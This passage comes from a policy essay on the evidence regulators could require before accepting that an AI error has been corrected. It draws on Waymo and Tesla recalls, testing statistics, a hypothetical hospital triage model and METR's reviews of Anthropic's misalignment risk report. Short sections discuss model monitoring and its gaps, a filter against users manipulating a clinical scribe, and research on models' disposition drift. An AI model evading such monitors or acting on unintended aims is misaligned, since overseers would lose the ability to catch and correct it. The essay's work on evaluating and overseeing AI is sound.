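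Waymo reported no collisions and 12 citations "related to this behavior", all from before the rollout finished. That phrase limits the count to one cause, so it would exclude a car that passed a bus for some other reason, even though the children would be in just as much danger.

The Austin school district made the first outside check. In a letter that NHTSA placed in its file, the district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. Five occurred after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district that software updates were in place to resolve the issue. In one of those five, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

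Those five violations aren't conclusive, because 5 November was the first day of the rollout and some of the cars may still have had the old software. A regulator needs to know which version each car was running. NHTSA asked Waymo for this on 3 December in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It also asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus, since ten violations in 100 encounters would be far worse than ten in 100,000.

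In its letter, NHTSA asked about explanation and correction separately, so a good answer about the cause wouldn't have excused Waymo from supplying the test results. NHTSA wanted the causes of each incident and a brief explanation of the decisions that led to it. If the video didn't make them clear, it wanted extra views of the software's perception and planning. It also asked for every relevant change since March 2020, and for the measures and criteria Waymo used to judge whether its cars were safe.

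By mid-January 2026 the Austin total had reached 24 violations, according to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026). That was five more in roughly two months, a period that included school holidays. The rate seems to have fallen, so the update may well have helped, but the numbers are small and the violations hadn't stopped. Waymo had also run tests with the district's buses in December, after installing the fix.

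One of the January violations came about differently. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a Waymo car correctly stopped for a bus that was picking up students. It then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan, a person who advises the cars from a distance, to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

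The NTSB's account is preliminary, but nothing in it suggests that the car's software registered it as blocking the bus. Waymo may have fixed the fault described in its recall while its cars kept passing buses for other reasons. In this case, the remote assistant, who should have been a safeguard, gave the wrong answer. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, which suggests that doing better than human drivers is a low standard.

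NHTSA opened its recall query into 2,895 vehicles on 6 November 2026. It will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the agency kept the total number of incidents confidential.

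Without the total number of incidents, "most" is hard to interpret. Waymo's cars had been widely using the faulty release for only about two months before the fix, whereas NHTSA opened its query nearly a year after the fix. Suppose there had been 10 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix and 12 in the 30 school weeks after it. Most would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 1.1 to 0.4. If Waymo's fleet had also grown, the rate per encounter would have fallen even further.

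Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. That is encouraging because the period includes the start of a new school year, but it also includes the summer holidays, and a violation only leads to a citation if somebody records it and issues a ticket. Even if the problem has gone away, a later change may have fixed it, and the November 2025 fix could have been inadequate.

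### Closed cases and missing remedies

An investigation can also end without anyone finding out whether a fix worked. NHTSA looked into a Tesla feature that lets owners move their cars with a phone app. Tesla released six updates to help the cars detect blocked cameras. NHTSA then closed the case, citing "low incident occurrence and low incident severity", as quoted in NTD's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla's Remote-Driving Feature, Citing Low Risk*.

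In July 2026 the agency closed another investigation, into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, because the demonstrated hazard to drivers was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Both decisions may be sensible uses of a small agency's time, but a company that cited either as proof that a fix had worked would be claiming more than NHTSA had found.

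In a third Tesla case, NHTSA is examining an update to the system that detects when a car's view of the road is poor (NHTSA, 2026). The agency wants to know how well the new version detects this, what warnings drivers get, which vehicles are receiving the update and which are compatible with it. Compatibility matters because a software fix that works in testing doesn't help a car, or a hospital scanner, that can't run it. The agency is also analysing six recent incidents that may be related.

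In two other recalls, Waymo acted before it had a correction. In one, its cars could slow down and then drive into standing water on higher-speed roads. Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps, and all affected vehicles had these interim measures by 20 April 2026. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, Waymo was still developing the final remedy, and the agency told the company that it had yet to supply the required description of that remedy.

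In the other case, the cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed. NHTSA noted that Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on the software. The company knew the new software had to detect the zones and stay out of them, but it didn't yet have a version that did. The restriction reduced the danger in the meantime without relying on an untested repair.

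The Austin school district had asked Waymo for a similar restriction, which would keep its cars off the road while students were getting on and off buses. In an email on 24 November, NHTSA asked the company whether it had done this or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district was still asking for the restriction in January. A pause during those hours would have prevented the violation at 7:55 a.m., even though the recall hadn't covered its apparent cause.

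### How far the driving cases generalise

Incidents continued after both fixes, although Waymo had stated a precise cause and Tesla a broad one. Each company gave a plausible cause, chose a remedy to match and installed it on nearly every vehicle. NHTSA learned that there might still be a problem only because people kept counting incidents. The Waymo case is more useful for judging explanations, because the company's account of the fault may be completely correct. A fix can remove one cause while another continues to produce the same harm, so it matters whether a regulator defines the error as the car passing a stopped school bus or as one cause of that, such as the software classifying the car as blocking the bus.

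We can't infer from these cases how often AI fixes fail. NHTSA opens a recall query when it has reason to doubt a remedy, so a fix that works is unlikely to lead to one. Both queries also come from one agency and concern one industry, and neither has produced a published finding that the remedy was inadequate. Human behaviour played a large part in both, with inattentive drivers in one case and a remote assistant in the other, so a model that only sorts messages might be simpler to repair.

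They do support the narrower claim that the harm may continue even when there is a specific explanation for it, the remedy fits that explanation, the maker says validation succeeded, and the remedy has been fully installed.

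## How much testing does it take to show that an error is gone?

To show that a model misses fewer than 1% of emergencies, a maker needs to test it on about 300 fresh emergencies with no misses. To show that it misses fewer than 1 in 10,000, the maker needs about 30,000, again with no misses. Showing that a change has helped takes far fewer cases, so a maker can easily have good evidence of an improvement but almost none that the error is gone.

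### A significant improvement that leaves most errors

In the experiment by Basu and colleagues, for example, the best steering result corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but lost 4 of the 65 correct detections, so sensitivity rose from 45% to 56%.

McNemar's test, a standard test for before-and-after results on the same cases, shows whether luck could explain the rise. It ignores the 121 hazards where the result stayed the same and uses only the 23 that changed. If steering made no real difference, each of those 23 would be equally likely to be a correction or a new error, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

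(|19 − 4| − 1)² / (19 + 4) = 196 / 23 ≈ 8.5

The "− 1" is a continuity correction, which makes the test a little more cautious when the counts are small. Chance alone would produce a value this large about 0.4% of the time (p ≈ 0.004), well below the usual 5% significance threshold.

The model still misses 60 of the 79 hazards it originally missed. If the test had ten times as many hazards in the same proportions, the test statistic would be about 97. That would be overwhelming evidence of an improvement, but the model would still miss 44% of hazards.

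Suppose a regulator also allowed a change to break at most 5% of the cases the model used to get right. Steering broke 4 of 65, or 6.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.4% to 14.8%. The true rate could be below 5%, but the maker hasn't shown that it is. This test was too small for any change to pass. Even if steering had broken none of the 65 cases, the interval would have run up to 5.6%. The maker would need to test at least 73 cases the model used to get right, with none broken.

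### Why the cases that revealed an error can't prove the repair

Suppose a model's answers vary from run to run, and it has an even chance of flagging each of 144 hazards. On the first run it misses about 72. The developer changes nothing and retests those 72, and the model flags about 36. The developer could then report that it had corrected half of the misses. If it retested all 144, it would see that the model also missed about 36 of the hazards it had flagged the first time.

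Engineers can also fit a change to the cases they have seen, as Basu and colleagues did when they calculated their steering direction from the same hazards they used to test it. McNemar's test can't detect this because it assumes that nobody used the test cases to design the change.

Choosing the best of several results adds to the problem. Basu and colleagues tried five steering strengths, and 19 of the 79 is the result for the best one. A simple adjustment is to multiply the p-value by the number of attempts. For five strengths, this gives about 0.02, which is still significant. For all 19 settings they tried across their four methods and a reworded prompt, it gives about 0.07, which is not significant. Correcting for all 19 is probably too strict, since similar strengths give similar results, but whether a result counts as significant can depend on how many attempts a maker discloses.

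The adjustment also doesn't correct the estimated size of the effect, which tends to be too large when researchers pick the best of several results. Kaplan's *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) measured how training on harmful advice changes a model's behaviour. In a preliminary run, the share of well-behaved answers to questions about the model's self-interest fell by about 18 percentage points. Kaplan chose that topic for further study because the shift was so clear, wrote new questions, and found a fall of 12 points.

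The triage maker can avoid all of this by using one set of messages to choose the strength and then testing only that strength, once, on held-out messages.

### Comparing the repair with a change that should do nothing

In a drug trial, some patients take a placebo because people often get better without treatment. A maker testing an AI repair similarly needs to compare it with a sham change that disturbs the model without addressing the fault.

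The simplest control is to test the same model twice without changing it. Kaplan did this with 40 model versions, using the self-interest questions. The two runs typically differed by about 3 points. In 2 of the 40 comparisons, the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero, about as many as chance would produce. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for analysing model tests, two scores for the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. If a maker reports a three-point gain without this check, the gain may be random variation.

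The right sham depends on the repair. For steering, the sham should push the model in a random direction at the same strength. Basu and colleagues found that at low strength the real direction did no better than a random one. They should also have run the steering code at strength zero to show how many results changed only because they generated the steered replies with different settings.

The sham control for retraining is a copy of the model trained for just as long on ordinary examples. Kaplan's unmodified model refused 87% of harmful requests, and a copy trained on harmful medical advice refused 62%. But a copy trained on correct advice refused only 79%, so some of the damage may have come from retraining itself. With only 35 requests in the test, the drop from 87% to 79% could also be due to chance.

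### The rule of three

Suppose the corrected triage model catches every one of *n* fresh hazards. Its true miss rate needn't be zero, because a model that occasionally misses one could have been lucky. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect score, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

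Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. Drug companies use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

To show with 95% confidence that an AI system misses fewer than 1% of hazards, a test must include at least 299 hazards, and the system must catch all of them. A hazard appeared in 6% of the real patient messages that Basu and colleagues collected. At that rate, a hospital would need about 5,000 messages to find that many hazards, and doctors would have to judge every message.

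Requiring a perfect score is also harsh, since a model with a true miss rate of only 0.5% would fail this test more often than not. The maker can allow a few misses by testing more cases, provided it sets the number of cases and the number of allowed misses in advance.

| Misses allowed | Hazards needed to show a rate below 1% | Messages needed, if 6% are hazards | Chance that a model missing 0.5% passes |
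|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 5,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 7,900 | 32% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 17,500 | 57% |
| 10 | 1,693 | 28,200 | 77% |

Testing soon becomes impractical for rarer errors. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 hazards without a miss, which requires half a million messages. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, audited eight sets of safety tests for language models, the largest with 2,100 prompts. Even a perfect score on the largest set could only show that the failure rate was below about 0.14%.

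Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, also calculated that a test with no failures can do little to distinguish a model from one that fails twice as often. If one model fails on 1 prompt in 1,000 and another on 1 in 2,000, the worse model is 77% as likely as the better one to get through 520 prompts without a failure.

Harder tests can reduce the number of prompts needed. If a tester could make a faulty model fail nine times out of ten but a sound one only once in ten, a single attempt would provide as much evidence as about 4,400 of those ordinary prompts. The triage maker could look for such messages by studying how its model failed before, and an explanation of the fault might help. But the failure rate on deliberately difficult messages isn't the rate the hospital will see.

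### Letting another AI mark the answers

Few hospitals could pay doctors to judge half a million messages, so a maker may want another AI model to judge them. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to allow for that model's mistakes. Doctors first check a small sample of the model's verdicts to estimate how often it recognises a real failure and how often it wrongly reports one. The pass mark must then account for both rates and the uncertainty in them.

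Suppose the AI marker recognises 90% of real misses but also marks 2% of good replies as misses. If the triage model truly misses 1% of hazards, the marker will report a rate of

0.02 + (0.90 − 0.02) × 0.01 ≈ 2.9%

Even if the triage model is perfect, the marker will still report 2%. The maker therefore has to distinguish 2.9% from 2% while knowing the marker's own error rates only roughly. If doctors had checked 500 good replies and 50 misses, then under Feng and colleagues' formula the reported rate on 30,000 hazards would have to be below about 1.8%, so even a perfect triage model would usually fail.

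The method works better when failures are common, as in one of Feng and colleagues' illustrations, where the limit is 25%. When failures are rare, doctors could read every reply that the marker flags as a miss, about 600 if the triage model is perfect, but they would not see the misses that the marker did not flag.

### When 300 cases are worth only 30

The rule of three assumes that the test cases are independent. Suppose the maker takes 30 emergencies, words each in ten ways, and the model catches all 300. If the model treats all wordings of an emergency alike, the maker has effectively tested only 30 cases, and the upper limit on the miss rate is about 10% instead of 1%. The actual upper limit is probably between those two figures.

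Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured this effect on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Accounting for questions that shared a passage tripled the margin of error, so the 9,622 questions were only about as informative as 1,000 independent ones.

Running the same case many times helps by averaging out the randomness in the model's answers, but it doesn't add independent cases either, so the maker learns nothing about other emergencies. Miller also advises against lowering the model's "temperature" setting to reduce that randomness for the test, unless people will use the model at that setting.

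Small subgroups cause a similar problem. Basu and colleagues' 132 physician-written hazards covered 18 categories, but only two were cardiac emergencies. Steerling, one of their two models, flagged both, which is still consistent with missing up to 78% of cardiac emergencies. To show a miss rate below 1% in each of the 18 categories, the maker would need about 5,400 hazards. Getting that many would take about 90,000 messages, even if all the categories were equally common.

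Makers can also be wrongly reassured when a test finds no significant difference between subgroups. When Basu and colleagues added patients' race or ethnicity to the physician-written cases, Steerling caught 64 of 132 hazards for Black patients and 49 of 132 for Hispanic patients. They found no significant difference in accuracy between the groups. But if the two sets are treated as separate samples, the gap in sensitivity is 11 points, with a 95% interval from just below zero to 23, so the test was too small to rule out a large difference. Because the cases were otherwise the same, comparing them pair by pair would probably have given a clearer answer.

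### Showing that nothing else got much worse

A test for side effects can also be too small. Kaplan estimated that the 35 harmful requests would not reliably reveal changes smaller than 11 to 23 points, depending on the models compared. A maker that found "no significant loss" on such a test could have missed a serious loss. Detecting a change half as large would require four times as many questions.

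Drug regulators have a better method, called non-inferiority testing. Before the trial, the company sets a margin, the largest loss it considers acceptable. According to the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), the company passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. A small trial has a wide interval, so a company that tests too few patients is likely to fail.

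In the hypothetical hospital's trial, the changed model misclassified 45 of the 900 routine messages that the original had classified correctly, and correctly classified 9 that the original had got wrong. Specificity therefore fell by 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.4 to 5.6. Whether the changed model passes depends on the margin, which is the largest fall allowed.

| Largest acceptable loss | Result |
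|---|---|
| 2 points | Fails, because the loss is almost certainly larger |
| 5 points | Not shown, because the loss could be as large as 5.6 |
| 6 points | Passes, although specificity has almost certainly fallen |

The last row is correct. FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) includes an example of a drug that is measurably worse than the standard treatment but still meets the non-inferiority standard.

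A company therefore has a strong incentive to choose a wide margin. *Through the looking glass*, an introduction to the method, describes investigators who work out the largest trial they can afford and then justify a margin that fits its size. When no feasible trial could be large enough, the EMA considers it bad practice to set an "arbitrary achievable margin" and wants the company to acknowledge that it can't meet the expected standard.

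An insensitive test is also easier to pass. If every message in the test is easy, the old and new models will both get nearly everything right and appear equivalent. One way to check a test's sensitivity is to run it on a model that the maker has deliberately made worse. If the test doesn't show the damage, a good result for the repaired model means very little. Kaplan did something similar by training models on known proportions of harmful advice.

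Both agencies wrote these documents for drug trials, and the FDA's excludes safety comparisons. The method still carries over to software fairly well, but it compares overall rates, so a change that fixed 50 cases and broke 50 others could pass. A regulator that cares about the 50 new errors needs a separate limit on how many working cases a fix can break.

### Errors too rare to test before release

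Some errors will be too rare to find until many people have used the system. A safety study of the inhaled painkiller methoxyflurane, *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, used the rule of three to plan for this. If none of 1,250 patients had liver problems, the researchers could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. But some patients develop liver problems whatever they take, so the researchers expected about 16 cases and added comparison groups. A hospital monitoring a triage model would have the same difficulty, because nurses miss emergencies too.

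By the same rule, a hospital needs to check about 3,000 emergencies to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error that occurs once in 1,000 emergencies. Suppose it receives 1,000 messages a week, of which 60 are emergencies. If doctors reread everything the model marks as routine, checking 3,000 emergencies will take about 50 weeks. If they reread a random tenth of those messages, it will take nearly ten years. Fifty similar hospitals that each reread a tenth and pooled their results could do it in about ten weeks.

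The count of cases should start again after each update, so a maker that updates its model every month might never collect enough on any one version.

Complaints can't replace rereading the messages. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulators tell drug companies not to use voluntary reports to calculate how common a side effect is. For any claim that no harm occurred, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly anyone looked for harm, and how many patients they followed and for how long.

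Adding a second check may not reduce the number of test cases a maker needs. If the model misses 1% of emergencies and a separate filter misses 1%, both will miss only 1 in 10,000 if their misses are independent, but an emergency described in vague words may well get past both. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites a proof that, without assuming independence, testing the parts of such a system separately gives no better guarantee than testing the whole. The maker therefore still needs 30,000 cases unless it can show that the two checks fail on different messages.

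### What the calculations can't settle

No formula determines how many extra false alarms are worth one more emergency caught. In drug trials, FDA leaves the final choice of margin partly to clinical judgment. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* adds that researchers typically have no clear consensus on what the margin should be. Patients, nurses and the maker could all reasonably want different margins for a triage model, and the maker shouldn't choose alone.

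The calculations also assume that the test cases resemble the ones the model will handle in use. Qwen, the other model in the triage experiment, correctly left unflagged over 90% of the harmless messages from real patients but only 68% of those the physician wrote. A false-alarm rate estimated from the physician's cases would therefore have been far too high for real messages, and adding more cases by the same physician would have narrowed the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

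Even with the right questions, a test can miss an error if the model runs differently in the test than in use. One of Kaplan's models could reason step by step before answering. After training in which three-quarters of the advice was harmful, it seemed almost unchanged with reasoning on. Its share of well-behaved answers was 1.2 points lower than that of a copy trained only on correct advice (95% interval from 3.2 points lower to 1.4 points higher). With reasoning off, the share was 30 points lower. A hospital that turned reasoning off to save money would be using a model with a serious fault, and the maker could have run any number of extra tests with reasoning on without finding it.

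## What standard of evidence could regulators set for a correction?

Regulators could grade the evidence for a correction on a six-step scale, from a stated cause to a test repeated by an independent party. They could ask for stronger evidence when the error can do more harm. US device law already contains parts of such a scale, but the rest would be new.

| Grade | What the maker has shown | Do existing rules require it? |
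|---|---|---|
| 1 | A cause | Yes for US medical devices; under the EU AI Act, only if the provider knows the system presents a risk |
| 2 | The change works on the reported cases | In effect for US devices, whose makers must review whether the action was effective |
| 3 | It works on held-out cases, and better than a sham change | FDA recommends held-out cases in change control plans; the sham is a proposal |
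| 4 | New errors stay within a limit set beforehand | US device makers must show that the change does no harm, but they choose the limit; a cap on individual regressions is a proposal |
| 5 | The error stays away in use and after updates | Partly, through monitoring duties; retesting the old error after every update is a proposal |
| 6 | Someone independent has repeated the test | Mostly a proposal, though an outside body assesses some modified devices in the EU |

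None of this binds a US bank repairing a credit model.

A stated cause comes first because it is the easiest evidence to supply. But a regulator shouldn't require it for the other grades, because a hospital is better off with an unexplained repair that passes every test than with an explained one that fails. It would be enough for the maker to describe what it investigated and how sure it is, although US device law requires more.

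The test on held-out cases needs two pass marks, one for the improvement over the sham change and one for the errors that remain. Without the second, a maker could reach grade 3 with a model that still misses most emergencies.

### How much evidence for how much harm

If a triage model causes a few needless phone calls about repeat prescriptions, showing that the change works on the reported cases is probably enough. A wrongly refused loan is more serious, but another lender can often undo the harm. The bank should have results on held-out cases and a limit on new errors before it says it has fixed the model. A missed emergency can kill, so the maker of a triage model that misses emergencies should have to reach all six grades.

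The regulator should also ask for more evidence if many people are affected or if nobody would notice a failed repair. Patients complain about needless calls, so someone would probably notice if that repair failed, but a nurse whom a bank wrongly turns down may never find out that the model was at fault.

US bank supervisors already scale their expectations in a similar way. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, a bank may need only to keep a minor model on a list and watch for changes. One suggested measure of a bank's reliance on a model is the size of the portfolio it affects. A regulator that wanted to protect applicants would instead count the people the model can refuse.

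### The triage model on the scale

Suppose the maker submits the changed model from the hospital's trial, along with some further results invented for this example. The regulator has set a limit of 5% on emergencies that the old model caught and the new one misses.

| Grade | Result | Reached? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cause | A signal that rises for emergencies barely affects the output | Yes, though it may be only part of the cause |
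| 2. Reported cases | The model now catches 22 of the 25 emergencies that doctors reported | Partly |
| 3. Held-out cases | It catches 82 of 100, against 70 for the old model and 71 for a copy retrained on ordinary messages | It beats the sham, but still misses 18 |
| 4. New errors | It misses 6 of the 70 emergencies that the old model caught (8.6%) | No |
| 5. Lasting effect | No data yet | No |
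| 6. Independent repeat | None | No |

The improvement is probably real. The change corrected 18 misses and caused 6, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only about 2% of the time. But the maker can't claim to have corrected the error. The true share of newly missed emergencies could be from 4% to 17%, so even a larger test would probably put it above the limit.

Refusing the change would also do harm. If the hospital receives 60 emergencies a week, the old model misses about 18 of them and the new one about 11, so each week of delay would leave about seven more emergencies in the routine pile.

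A regulator can avoid this by giving permission to install a change separately from permission to call the error corrected. The hospital would get the better model now, provided a nurse rereads the routine pile the same evening. The maker could drop the rereading only after reaching the remaining grades. Under FDA's change control plans, by contrast, a change that misses a pass mark can't be used unless the agency clears it separately.

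### Who has proposed something similar

Several proposals cover parts of the scale. One is to use safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Two of the safety standards for health software in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) rely on them. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) reports that neither standard defines what evidence a safety case should contain about an AI system's transparency or changes in its performance over time. Gigiu, a registered nurse, proposes building explainability into the whole process.

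A safety case could help if it used the explanation to support only a limited claim. For the triage model, the neglected signal could support the claim that the maker has found a cause of the error. Only test results could support the separate claim that the model now catches emergencies. A reviewer who saw both claims written out would notice if the second had no evidence.

Lee and colleagues, who studied recalls of AI medical devices, suggest requiring makers to test devices prospectively, or granting time-limited clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data. A regulator could apply the second idea to corrections. Permission to run the triage model without the evening reread might expire after a year, for example, unless the maker showed that the old error hadn't returned. Unlike permanent permission, this would give the maker a reason to collect the data.

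Requiring a full clinical trial for every correction would be excessive. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) reports that FDA had authorized more than 1,450 AI devices by the end of 2025, and that randomized trials supported fewer than 2% of those it cleared. A regulator would be asking for much better evidence for the correction than for the original product. Trials are also less necessary for software, because the hospital can run the old and new models on the same message, whereas a patient can't both take a drug and not take it. A randomized trial would still help determine whether nurses act on the new model's flags.

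The UK's medical device regulator, the MHRA, has studied a version of the scale in practice. Its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) describes a plan for updating an NHS tool that summarises patients' records when they leave hospital. The developers continuously measure how often the tool invents or omits content, and an update can't go ahead unless it meets thresholds on those measures. They can therefore use the same measures to test a correction before release and to check afterwards that its effect lasts.

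MHRA also concluded that thresholds should be clinically meaningful as well as statistically detectable. With enough messages, a maker could show that its change catches one more emergency in 1,000, but that would matter very little if the AI still missed 180 in 1,000.

### Deciding what counts as an error

Basu and colleagues call most directly for regulators to demand evidence that interpretability tools work. They also want regulatory standards to distinguish explicitly between understanding what a model represents and being able to use that knowledge to correct errors. They support this distinction by citing Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. But that paper examines how often doctors disagree when they judge AI systems' medical answers, and doesn't test interpretability tools.

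That disagreement is a problem for any standard based on counting errors. HealthBench is a set of test conversations about health in which doctors judged whether an AI system's reply met a stated criterion. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the doctors disagreed on 22.5% of 29,511 cases, and on 25.8% of those about emergency referrals. If the hospital's doctors disagreed that often about which messages were urgent, a pass mark of 1% would mean little, because the model's score would depend on which doctors' judgments the maker used.

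Replacing unusually strict or lenient doctors wouldn't reduce disagreement much, since differences between individuals explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Giving doctors better information might reduce it slightly. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when a case lacked context or had ambiguous wording, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Missing information accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most disagreement would remain.

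For the triage model, doctors could review each message alongside the patient's record and what happened to the patient afterwards. The maker could then apply the pass mark to the messages on which the doctors agree and report the disputed ones separately. It should set the rule for excluding cases before anyone sees the model's answers. Otherwise, it could exclude embarrassing misses by calling them disputed.

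### An outside judge who agreed with the conclusion

An independent reviewer can agree with a company's conclusion and still find its evidence inadequate, as happened in October 2026 with Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The report resembles a safety case and sets out numbered claims, such as that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Anthropic concluded that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting on aims their makers didn't intend) was low.

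Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and they gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

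A regulator judging a correction needs to identify why the system is safe, because the conclusion holds only as long as the reason does. If a model is safe because it isn't very capable, a more capable model needs a new assessment. A regulator might also conclude that the hospital's patients are safe because a nurse rereads the routine pile every evening. The nurse's checks wouldn't show that the maker had repaired the model, and the conclusion would no longer hold if the hospital gave the nurse another job.

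The review was also limited as an independent check. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto or redact the review, although it made no redactions.

METR had much more access for two publications in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help other developers. Readers can therefore see METR's verdict but can't check much of the reasoning behind it.

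Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks the independence the law requires of financial auditors. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. This is a fair objection to relying on a voluntary arrangement, however good METR's work is.

To reach grade 6, a maker should need more than a reviewer it chose itself. The regulator could pick the tester, give it a legal right to the model and the data, and publish the verdict even if the maker objects. The regulator would also need to specify what the tester must find out. In July 2026 METR published a proposal for investigating AI agents that violate human intent. It covers the questions investigators should answer, the access they might need, and how they should share their findings.

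### When no correction meets the standard

If the maker can't show that it has corrected the error, the regulator must rely on compensating controls or take the system out of use. These measures can fail too, so each needs its own evidence.

| Measure | In the triage case | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Nurses read every message in order of arrival | Emergencies don't wait longer than they did with the model |
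| Narrower use | The model sorts only prescription requests | Few emergencies arrive as prescription requests |
| Overlay | The hospital raises the urgency score of every patient over 75 | A new count of misses and false alarms |
| Output blocking | A filter marks any message about chest pain as urgent | Results on real messages, and regular checks that the filter is running |
| Human review | A nurse rereads the routine pile the same evening | The share of emergencies she finds there |
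| Probe | A probe picks out likely misses for the nurse to read | The share of the model's misses that it picks out |

Withdrawing a model can also put patients at risk. If 900 routine messages arrive with 100 emergencies and nobody sorts them, a patient with a stroke may wait behind dozens of people who want repeat prescriptions. A fair standard would compare the model with what staff achieve without it. MHRA's advisers considered whether AI transcription should make fewer than one error in 100, and clinicians acknowledged that they couldn't guarantee that accuracy themselves.

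MHRA describes an output filter that worked in virtual tests but had no significant effect in real use, although such filters are attractive because they are quick to install and easy to understand. The filter was meant to stop people from manipulating TORTUS, a system that listens to consultations and drafts the notes, into doing other things. Real users weren't trying to do that. A second safeguard, which removed invented content, worked in both virtual tests and real use. With guardrails active, about 20% of real notes showed signs of going beyond the system's intended purpose, compared with 39% without them.

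A filter can also stop working without anyone noticing. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier related to chemical and biological weapons. The hospital could guard against this by sending a few test messages about chest pain through the complete system every day and raising an alarm if any was marked routine.

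### How well people catch a model's errors

The evidence on human review is mostly discouraging. Ankolekar (2026) describes automation bias, in which clinicians defer to an algorithm even when it conflicts with their own judgment, and cites a prospective study of radiologists reading mammograms. Clinicians typically receive a score and a recommendation without the reasoning, and have little time to investigate. Doctors corrected little of the bias in the care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. In a case outside medicine, a remote assistant wrongly cleared a Waymo car to pass a school bus.

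Review can also get worse as the model improves. Participants in MHRA's workshops noted that people may check a product less carefully once it has proved reliable. TORTUS, for example, had a precision of 98.9% in real use, so a reviewer would find roughly one mistake in every 90 items. In the triage case, if the model missed only 1% of 60 weekly emergencies, the nurse would reread some 800 routine messages a week and find an emergency about once a fortnight, which would make it hard for anyone to stay alert.

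The hospital can measure this by planting messages from past emergencies, with the names changed, among the routine ones. The system would tell the nurse that a message was a test as soon as she flagged it, so she wouldn't ring a patient who didn't exist. If she caught 54 of 60 planted emergencies, her true catch rate would probably be between 80% and 95%. At 80%, rereading would reduce the 18 misses in the hospital's trial to about 4.

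The hospital should repeat the exercise, since a good result in the first month may not last. MHRA suggests tracking how long reviewers spend on each item and how much they edit. These signs of attention are easier to collect but indirect. They can show, for example, that a nurse who clears 800 messages in ten minutes isn't reading them.

A probe could make the job easier by flagging which messages she should reread, as Basu and colleagues suggest. On the most pessimistic reading of their results, their probe caught about 90% of hazards and wrongly flagged about 6% of harmless cases. In the hospital's trial, the changed model put 792 messages in the routine pile, including the 18 missed emergencies. A probe with those error rates would flag about 62 of these messages, including about 16 of the 18 emergencies.

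The nurse could read 62 messages far more carefully than 792. However, this calculation assumes that the probe detects the emergencies the model misses as well as it detects the others. If the model and the probe both miss an emergency because the message is vague, the nurse won't read it. The maker would have to test the probe on the model's actual misses, and on real patients' messages, where there is the least evidence that it works.

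### Cost and delay

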